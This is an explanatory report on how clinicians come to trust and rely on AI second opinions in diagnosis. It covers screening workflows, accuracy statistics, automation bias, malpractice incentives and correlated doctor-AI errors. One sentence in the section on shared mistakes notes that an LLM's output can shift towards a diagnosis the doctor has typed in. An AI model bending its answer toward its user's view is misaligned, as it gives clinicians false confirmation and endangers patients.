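# Clinicians' trust in AI that confirms a diagnosis: what it assumes and when it is misplaced

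## How AI is used as a second opinion in diagnosis

An AI second opinion is a machine-learning system's output on a case, which a clinician uses to confirm or question her own diagnosis. Radiologists have the most such systems to choose from, many of them for mammograms (breast X-rays). Other tools read heart tracings, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and some doctors now put cases to large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text, such as ChatGPT. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, an AI system supplies an interpretation, such as a suspected lesion, a risk estimate or the name of a disease. A laboratory analyser, by contrast, supplies data that the clinician then interprets. When the AI's interpretation matches the doctor's own, it can make her feel surer.

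Take a radiologist near the end of a long list of screening mammograms. She reads a scan as clear. The software shows nothing either, no outline and no alert, so she signs the report and opens the next scan. Her reasoning, if she spelled it out, would be something like "it agrees with me, so I am probably right". That is a sensible thing to think, and many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram for much the same reason. But the inference rests on five assumptions:

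1. Correct construction: the developers built the system on sound data with the right answers attached, and tested it properly.
2. Clinical understanding: the output responds to the disease itself, and not to something that merely accompanies the disease in the training data.
3. No tampering: nobody has altered the scan, the system or its training data so as to change the output.
4. Independent errors: the software is no likelier to miss a cancer because she has missed it.
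5. A clinician who catches mistakes: if the output were wrong, she would notice and overrule it.

A radiologist trusts an AI's output if she believes it is right, or right often enough to act on, and relies on it if she signs the report based on it. She may rely on an output she half doubts, for example when she has forty scans left to read. Trust is misplaced when it exceeds the system's actual reliability for the case at hand. Software with an excellent average record may still deserve little trust on a kind of scan that was rare in its training data.

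### What the system produces

Radiologists have had computer-aided detection for about 30 years. In the older systems, engineers defined by hand the features to look for, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies). Modern systems use deep learning to derive the features from examples.

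Each training example pairs a mammogram with a label, "cancer" or "no cancer", taken perhaps from a biopsy or from years of follow-up. The system uses a long series of arithmetic operations, with millions of adjustable numbers, to turn the scan's pixel values into a score *s* between 0 and 1. The adjustable numbers start out random, and so does the score. The training procedure then measures how far each score is from its label. A common measure is −log *s* for a scan with cancer and −log(1 − *s*) for a scan without, so for a scan with cancer, a score of 0.9 gives about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The procedure shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers this measure, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Finally, the developers test the system on scans that were not used in training.

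At no step does anyone tell the system what a tumour is. Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the cost will do.

Developers turn the score into advice by choosing a threshold above which the software marks the scan. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, shows a typical display, the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer, with the lesion outlined and a suspicion score attached. The display gives the radiologist no reasons for the outline or the score.

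An LLM takes a clinician's written account of a case and returns possible diagnoses, with reasons for and against, in fluent prose. The question is open, whereas a mammogram tool answers a single fixed one. Image software receives the same pixels whether or not the radiologist noticed the lesion, but an LLM often works from what the clinician typed, so the account will lack any finding she overlooked. An LLM can also give different answers to the same account. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper links some of these devices' particular risks to this variability.

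An LLM can also comment on the doctor's own reasoning. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed a case separately. The system then wrote a summary of where the two assessments agreed and differed, with comments on each point. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. Average accuracy was 85% with the AI's opinion first and 82% with it second, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75%. When the AI agrees with the doctor, a written commentary gives much more detail than a blank screen and is more persuasive, whether or not it is correct.

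### Where the tool sits in the workflow

The value of an AI output that matches a clinician's diagnosis depends partly on when the clinician sees it. Breast screening offers the clearest examples because the procedure radiologists follow is already explicit. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

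Software can sort the list of scans before anyone reads it, which radiologists call triage. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women at 12 German sites where radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use an AI-supported viewer. The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists using the viewer still read those scans, but spent a median of 16 seconds on them, against 30 seconds for scans that the software left unclassified. Some of that gap must come from the tagged scans being easier, but the study could not measure reading times without the AI, so it cannot show how much comes from the tag itself. Further assessment confirmed 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations, not counting cancers that the radiologists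 also missed.

A second option is to show the AI's output during the reading. Colonoscopy software does this by marking possible polyps on the live video while the doctor moves the instrument. The mark can draw her attention to something she would have missed. But because it appears before she has formed her own view, nobody can tell afterwards what she would have concluded alone. This makes it harder to detect automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves.

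The German viewer also had a feature called the safety net, which gave advice only after the radiologist had read the scan. An alert appeared only if she called the scan unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious. It marked the region and prompted her to reconsider. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer.

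The radiologist in the example at the start uses something like this safety net. In the AI group, the software tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal and rated 1.5% as highly suspicious. The other 39% fell in between and got neither a tag nor an alert. So when she calls a scan clear and no alert appears, the software may have tagged the scan as normal or left it unclassified. If she doesn't check for the tag, she will interpret both results as agreement.

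Finally, software can replace one of the two readers. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study from the Norwegian screening programme, describes a full version of this and a partial one, in which the software first divides the scans into low and high risk. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) modelled a variant on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. No second radiologist would read the scan if the first radiologist and the software both saw no reason to recall the woman. This rule assumes that the first radiologist is probably right when the software agrees with her. At one setting, it would have cut the reading workload by 37% without missing any cancer that routine double reading found. But this was a simulation. Two people read every scan in the actual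 service, and nobody knows how the first radiologist would have read the scans if she had known that no colleague would read them after her.

The Aberdeen service also used the software live, after the ordinary double reading. Human reviewers saw its output only when it flagged a woman for recall and the double reading had not. This happened for 1,345 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers.

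Saving labour is a large part of the appeal of using AI as a second opinion, and how much it saves depends on where it is used in the workflow. In their meta-analysis of AI screening strategies, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that using AI for triage consistently halves radiologists' workload without reducing detection, whereas using it as the second reader may only shift the work to the meetings that settle disagreements.

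### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three numbers describe how a reader, human or machine, performs on a group of patients. Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 100 have cancer. These figures are invented, but the cancer rate is close to that in Aberdeen, where routine reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the scan | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
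| Software shows nothing | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the reader calls positive, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the reader calls negative, here 8,910 out of 9,900, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease, here 1%.

Sánchez cites a trial in which an AI system checked people with diabetes for eye damage, with no specialist reading the images, and reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. In a large Swedish mammography trial, radiologists working with AI reached 80.5% and 98.5%, but those figures are little help in judging the software alone.

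Much of the software's accuracy when it shows nothing comes from the low prevalence in the table. It is right for 8,910 of 8,930 such women, or 99.8%. But software that never marked a single scan, with a sensitivity of zero, would still be right for 99% of the women in the table, because 99% of them are healthy. A radiologist who judges her software by how often its blank screen is correct will therefore find almost any product impressive.

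Sensitivity and specificity also change with the threshold, and as one rises the other falls. The vendor of the Aberdeen software supplied four settings, from the most specific to the most sensitive. de Vries and colleagues ran the live extra review at the second most specific. They calculated that the most specific setting would have led to fewer recalls but missed one of the 11 additional cancers. So what a radiologist can infer when the software flags nothing depends on a setting chosen beforehand, which she may not know.

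### How widely doctors use it

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026) quotes the lead author on a study of the same list, who says one reason is that radiologists already had digital images, common file standards and systems that deliver a scan to the person reading it.

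The total number of devices on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list is both too high and too low as a count of AI second opinions. The list includes MRI scanners, ultrasound machines and surgical robots alongside products that detect cancers or strokes, and a scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images doesn't give an opinion. The FDA also warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it finds the devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in their public documents. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA regulates only some AI applications in health care as devices.

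Authorisation also shows less than a clinician might assume. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study which found that researchers had evaluated three of 1,357 cleared devices for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

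In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February, 17% reported using AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure, 81% for "awareness or use" of AI, includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The remaining 72% named at least one use, and most of those uses were paperwork and summaries. These figures are self-reported, and the association cautions that changes to the questionnaire limit comparison between years.

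The 17% may well be an undercount. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, and asking an LLM what the guidelines recommend for a patient with these symptoms is close to asking it for a diagnosis. An LLM used for diagnosis is probably not on the FDA's list, because according to Mesko the agency had not authorised any LLM-based device by September 2026.

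## Why overworked clinicians come to rely on the tool

A radiologist at the end of a long day still has thirty chest CTs to read. The software marks nothing on the next one. She knows it often misses tumours in scarred lungs, and this patient's lungs are scarred. But a proper check would mean going through several hundred images again, so she relies on the output without trusting it and signs the report.

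Her colleague opens a scan on which the software has outlined a nodule. He believes the software because he has seen it get dozens of these right. He still measures the nodule, compares it with last year's scan and orders a biopsy based on what he finds. He would have done the same with the software switched off, so he trusts the output without relying on it.

Neither doctor's attitude changes how reliable the software is. Distinguishing trust, reliance and reliability helps in choosing a remedy. A warning about scarred lungs would not help the tired radiologist, who already knows about them and needs more time.

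A doctor's reliance on the tool also depends on how much she trusts herself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee and Moray (1992), who found a trade-off between trust in automation and self-confidence. People tend to go along with a system when they trust it more than their own judgement. So a doctor who becomes less sure of herself can come to rely more on software that has not improved.

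### How the habit forms

Clinicians usually come to rely on the tool because of their caseload. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which the head of every UK radiology department replied, puts the national shortage of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. The college expects the shortage to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes. Between 2024 and 2025, demand for complex imaging grew by 9% and the workforce by 4.3%. The college measures the shortage against the staffing it considers safe and effective, and it is campaigning for more posts. But AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* also reports a backlog, with nearly a million scan results in England taking longer than a month in 2025. The UK is worse off than most rich countries, with 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people against an OECD average of 12.8, according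 to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*.

AI has not yet relieved the pressure much. Three-quarters of UK departments now use it, and over half use it to help interpret images. Of those, nearly three-quarters told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload. This is some evidence that radiologists have not handed their reading over to the software, because relying on it wholesale should save time. It is also consistent with radiologists reading every scan in full and then checking the software's marks as well.

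Checking the software takes more work when it finds nothing. If it outlines a spot, the radiologist can look at that spot, but if it marks nothing, she has to read the whole scan to check the result properly. In the invented screening figures used earlier, the software marked nothing for 8,930 women, and 20 of them had cancer, or about one in 450. If a full reading takes 14 seconds longer than a quick look, which was the gap between tagged and unclassified scans in the German mammography study, she would spend about an hour and three-quarters on extra checking for each cancer the software had missed, and she might still not see the cancer.

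Meanwhile the software keeps being right. With the same figures, the chance that 100 blank screens in a row are all correct is (8,910/8,930)¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. If the software caught only 40 of the 100 cancers instead of 80, that chance would still be 51%. A long run of correct outputs is therefore weak evidence of which of the two products she has. She won't hear about most of the failures either, since a missed cancer can take a year or more to come to light. Runs like this still build trust, which is presumably why one mammography experiment on automation bias began with ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones.

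The display adds to a clinician's reliance on the tool. A suspicion score of 0.93 looks like a measurement, but it doesn't show whether the scan resembles those in the training data. Displaying reasons for the score may make the problem worse, because explanations are known to increase trust in a system, as Rosbach and colleagues note.

Finally, the radiologist changes where she looks. If cancers usually turn up inside the software's outlines, it makes sense to look there first, and when time is short she may look only there. She can then make omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the software did not flag it. She may come to rely on the software this way without deciding to, and once she stops searching outside the outlines, she no longer finds the cancers it missed.

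### Does time pressure make experts follow wrong advice?

All this makes it plausible that overwork causes over-reliance, but there is little direct evidence. Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on medical experts that varied both time pressure and AI assistance.

Twenty-eight people who work in pathology took part in the study, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. Each looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make this estimate before genetic tests, because a sample with too little tumour DNA can give a false negative. They normally estimate by eye, since counting cells takes too long, and they often disagree with one another.

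Everyone first made the estimates alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images again with an AI system's estimate, a display of the cells it had detected and some example images as an explanation. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real system that the researchers had trained on one collection of breast cancer images and then used on images from three collections, so it was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

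The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the reference answer, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case as automation bias if a pathologist had been right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice from the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, pathologists corrected a wrong first answer after seeing correct advice.

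| | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error, all estimates with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average error, all estimates without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong to begin with. In those cases, bad advice could not have replaced a correct answer. The rate must have been higher among estimates where the pathologist was right at first and the AI was wrong.

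But some of the 38 changes may have been unrelated to the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% for a slide one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many answers would have crossed the threshold anyway. The AI round always came second, so practice may explain part of the drop in average error.

The countdown made no difference to how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. It seemed to make the resulting errors larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely within each group. If the cases are treated as independent, the gap is about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance produces gaps of that size quite often. The researchers reported only descriptive figures because they had so few cases.

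Their measure of reliance gives firmer evidence. It compares how far a pathologist moved from her first estimate with how far she still was from the AI's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If her first estimate was 20%, the AI's was 40% and her final one was 30%, her reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

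Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a rational person would move about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice, so a score near 0.5 is not a sign of blind obedience. People typically move only about 30%. The pathologists also gave the AI much more weight when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own first attempt, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, though bad advice still shifted their estimates.

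More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and those who had been more confident when working alone relied on it slightly less. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but the causation could run in either direction, since someone who has just moved towards the AI's answer may feel more confident because they now agree with it.

A countdown reproduces the hurry of overwork but not the fatigue, the interruptions or the long run of cases. The researchers acknowledge that deadlines in pathology come from the number of specimens rather than a time limit on each one. The countdown also had a fairly mild effect, adding less than two percentage points to the average error of pathologists working alone. A real backlog might increase error more.

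Earlier studies disagree about whether people depend more on automation under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which they did and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues listed mental workload among the possible causes of automation bias, along with inexperience and trust in the system. The theory is that people with little attention to spare save effort by accepting the advice. In the studies reviewed, people changed correct answers after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases, close to the rate in the pathology experiment.

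Most research has linked automation bias to multitasking. But Lyell and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that it also appears when people have only one task, and suggested that the difficulty of verifying the output may be a separate cause. Shorter lists would help, but if that is right, a rested doctor with a short list could still over-rely on a tool whose output is hard to check.

So hurried experts seem to rely on AI somewhat more, and they may make bigger mistakes when it misleads them. But the pathology experiment does not show that they follow wrong advice more often. It also does not test clinicians at the end of an exhausting shift, which is the situation behind the worry about overwork.

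### The legal incentive to agree

Fear of a lawsuit gives doctors another reason to go along with the software, whether or not they believe it. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, fear of being sued was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of respondents. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so if a radiologist wrongly overrules a mark, the patient's lawyer can find it.

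Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how this looks to jurors in a study for *NEJM AI*, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The radiologist was wrong in every version, but the AI's findings varied. In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had caught what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

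The penalty for disagreeing with the AI is much clearer than any reward for agreeing with it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports 652 participants for one case and 682 for the other, with each group divided among five versions. That leaves about 130 people per version, so the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

The AI's agreement protected the radiologist better when participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. The proportion siding with the patient then fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and that seeing the error rates corrects this. But in screening, where few women have cancer, the false omission rate is low for almost any product.

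The group's next study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, looked at the radiologist's own conduct. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario. A patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a CT scan to rule out bleeding, because the planned drug would make a bleed worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist concludes there is no bleed, and the patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

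The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 participants. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's output already available, and others that the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it. Among participants told of one look, 106 of 142 (74.7%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two. If the number of looks made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in about two of every 10,000 such experiments. The 52.9% is close to the 56% who found a breach in the earlier study when the radiologist had no AI.

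A second reading can help a radiologist's defense with jurors even when it leads to the same wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the suggestion that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. That explanation seems to fit the case poorly, since the radiologist in the story overruled the AI. Perhaps jurors give credit for taking more care.

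Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output may guard against automation bias, but it can take longer, and Bettelheim questions whether doctors have the time. A radiologist with time for only one reading is in a weaker legal position if she overrules a mark that turns out to be correct. The staff shortage and the fear of a lawsuit both give her a reason to agree with the software.

Workload and the threat of a lawsuit favour different kinds of agreement, though. A long worklist tempts radiologists to agree when the tool marks nothing, because agreeing saves a full reading. The threat of a lawsuit tempts them to act on a mark, because ordering one more scan is little trouble and protects them if the mark was right. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which protects the doctor but subjects patients to extra tests and anxiety.

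The pattern may not be limited to American jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave a case to 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the case, which was about treatment rather than diagnosis, a doctor gave a cancer patient either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, with or against the AI's advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

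All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives nonstandard care, so the effect of the AI's advice has to be separated from the effect of the dose by comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's backing therefore raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised ratings of the nonstandard dose by about three-quarters of a point and made no clear difference for the standard one. These results run against legal scholars' earlier worry that the law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, as described in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen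 and Stremitzer, 2021).

These participants all judged a written scenario. In a real American trial, jurors hear rival expert witnesses argue over what a reasonable doctor would have done, which could shrink or enlarge the effect. Courts have decided few cases that would show how AI changes a radiologist's liability. The experiments show that radiologists would have some reason to change their readings for fear of jurors, but not that they do.

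Following the software's advice doesn't protect a doctor legally either. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an Alabama case over a patient's death in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In Britain, Medical Protection, a non-profit organisation that defends doctors, says they risk an accusation of negligence if they reject good advice and may become the "liability sink" if they follow bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*).

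In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy also covers doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation. This second protection would reduce the incentive to agree with the AI, because a radiologist could overrule its mark without taking on extra legal risk.

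## How much agreement between doctor and machine proves

If a radiologist goes along with the software to save time or to protect herself in court, her agreement adds no new information about the patient. Even if she has read the scan properly and the software agrees, she may have learned less than she thinks.

A doctor can judge how much she has learned from an AI second opinion by how much it changes the probability of a diagnosis. The AI's output confirms the diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis more probable than it was after her own reading, which she has already taken into account. If the AI agrees with her but the probability stays the same, its agreement does not confirm the diagnosis.

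Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up in patients with the disease, divided by how often it turns up in patients without the disease. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of disease unchanged. For a positive reading by the doctor, the ratio is her sensitivity divided by her false alarm rate, which is 1 minus her specificity.

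The AI's output needs more care. The doctor has already called this patient positive, so what matters is how the AI performs on patients she calls positive (the bar means "given"):

likelihood ratio of the AI's agreement = P(AI positive | disease, doctor positive) / P(AI positive | no disease, doctor positive)

Vendors publish sensitivity and specificity for all patients together. Those figures can replace the ones in the formula only if the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's. Among patients with the disease, the AI must be no more likely to miss the ones she missed, and among healthy patients, it must be no more likely to raise a false alarm where she did. Even if their errors are independent, the two can still agree most of the time, since both respond to the disease.

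### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 200 of them have the disease, so the prior probability is 20%. The doctor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and the AI has 0.90 for both.

The doctor calls a patient positive. That call has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8, which raises the odds of disease from 0.25 to 2. Odds of 2 equal a probability of 2/(2 + 1), or 66.7%. The AI then calls the same patient positive.

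If the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10, or 9. The odds that her diagnosis is correct rise from 2:1 to 18:1, and the probability rises to 18/19, or 94.7%.

Suppose the AI repeats half of the doctor's misses and half of her false alarms, while its overall accuracy stays the same. She missed 40 of the 200 diseased patients, so the AI misses 20 of those. With a sensitivity of 0.90, it misses only 20 in total, so it catches all 160 that she caught, and the numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1. She raised 80 false alarms among the 800 healthy patients, and the AI repeats 40 of them, so the denominator is 40/80, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises the odds of disease to 4 and the probability to 80%.

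Finally, suppose the AI merely copies her, so that its accuracy equals hers. It agrees with her every time, whether or not the patient is ill, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of illness stays at 66.7%.

The same steps apply when both call the patient negative. The doctor's negative reading has a ratio of 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, which lowers the odds to 0.056 and leaves a 5.3% risk of disease. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, its agreement has a ratio of 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, and cuts the risk to 0.6%. If the AI repeats half of her errors, it calls negative 20 of the 40 diseased patients she missed and 680 of the 720 healthy patients she cleared. Its agreement then has a ratio of 0.5/0.944, or 0.53, and lowers the risk only to 2.9%.

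| The AI's errors | Both positive: diseased, healthy | Probability of disease | Both negative: diseased, healthy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the doctor's | 144, 8 | 94.7% | 4, 648 | 0.6% |
| Half of hers repeated | 160, 40 | 80.0% | 20, 680 | 2.9% |
| Copied from her | 160, 80 | 66.7% | 40, 720 | 5.3% |

The AI has the same sensitivity and specificity in the first two rows, so a doctor can't tell from the vendor's accuracy figures which row applies to her. But when she and the AI both call a patient positive, they are wrong about one time in 19 in the first row and one time in five in the second.

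How often the AI agrees with her is also a poor guide to how much its agreement proves. They agree on 804 of the 1,000 patients in the first row, 900 in the second and all 1,000 in the third. Highly accurate readers also agree often, so frequent agreement doesn't prove that their errors overlap. But for a given level of accuracy, the more often the AI agrees with her, the weaker each agreement is as evidence that the diagnosis is right.

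In screening, the risk of cancer after two clear readings is tiny whether or not the errors are independent, so the effect of shared errors is easier to see by counting missed cancers. The screening software described earlier missed 20 of 100 cancers. If the radiologist also misses 20, and the errors are independent, both miss about 4, and those women get two clear results. If the software repeats half of her misses, that number rises to 10, and if it repeats them all, to 20.

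### Why doctors and AI make the same mistakes

Some cases are hard for any reader. A small, faint tumour in dense breast tissue gives a radiologist little to see and gives the software few pixels that differ from their surroundings. This difficulty alone can make their errors overlap. Suppose half of all cancers are easy and nobody misses them, while the radiologist and the software each independently miss 40% of the hard half. Each then misses 20% of all cancers. Both miss 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all cancers, twice the 4% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

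*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists had missed in a double-reading programme. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for hospitals to audit doctors' and LLMs' errors on the same cases, cites that study as evidence that lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI, and calls this a partly shared blind spot. As far as its authors know, current reporting standards for clinical AI don't require developers to measure how far doctors' and AI's errors overlap.

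Errors also overlap in written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems, including a product called Doctorina, on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five systems gave the wrong first-choice diagnosis. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered was wrong as well. Those seven cases may have been hard, but their reference answers could also be wrong, or the written cases could lack the detail needed to reach them.

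Doctorina's first diagnosis was wrong in 27 cases, but at least one of the other four systems was right in 19 of them. A doctor might therefore learn something by asking a second AI. She would probably learn less by asking one LLM to answer as a cardiologist and then as a neurologist, since both answers come from the same model. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) built panels in which one LLM plays several specialists, and they warn that consensus cannot serve as a measure of quality.

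Training labels can cause shared errors too. Suppose radiologists generally regard some faint pattern as harmless when it is occasionally cancer. If developers take their labels from radiologists' reports, nearly every scan with that pattern will be labeled "no cancer", and training will push the software to give such scans low cancer scores. The software will agree with the next radiologist who dismisses the pattern, because its labels came from people with the same training as hers. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the test labels come from similar reports.

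Biopsy results make better labels because they depend on more than the appearance of the scan. But doctors mostly biopsy what looks suspicious, so biopsies would not correct the labels of scans they dismissed. Following patients for years would catch more of those mislabeled scans. It is hard to say how much of the overlap between the doctor's and the machine's errors comes from labels, because difficult cases also lead both to make the same mistakes.

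The doctor and the AI can also make the same mistake because one answer influenced the other. A doctor who sees the AI's output first may anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting point. An LLM's output can likewise shift towards a diagnosis that the doctor has typed in.

### When doctor and AI are wrong together

When a doctor and an AI make the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have deferred to the AI, which is automation bias, or may have made the same mistake independently. If difficult cases mislead both, many of these matches would occur even if the doctor never saw the AI's output. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know what the same doctor would have concluded alone.

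Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, collected that information. Eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, four senior and four junior, diagnosed 658 cases from tissue slides. There were four tasks:

- deciding whether a tumour in a biopsy had started in the lung or spread there
- deciding whether tissue frozen during an operation was benign or malignant
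- distinguishing two common types of lung cancer
- naming the organ where a metastatic tumour had started, out of five

Each pathologist diagnosed every case twice, once with the AI's prediction and once without it, with a four-week break between rounds. Half had the AI's prediction in the first round and half in the second.

The eight pathologists' average accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it, and all eight improved. The AI's own predictions were right 97.7% of the time. The pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 on a 10-point scale.

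The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. These came from only 15 cases, each read by eight people. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. Guo and colleagues write that pathologists adopted the wrong label in 77.5% of these readings, which suggests that they would have done better without the AI. Their unaided diagnoses of the same cases show that most would not have:

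| Diagnosis without the AI | Diagnosis with the AI's wrong prediction on display | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 |
| Right | Same wrong answer as the AI | 12 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer as the AI | 81 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 1 |

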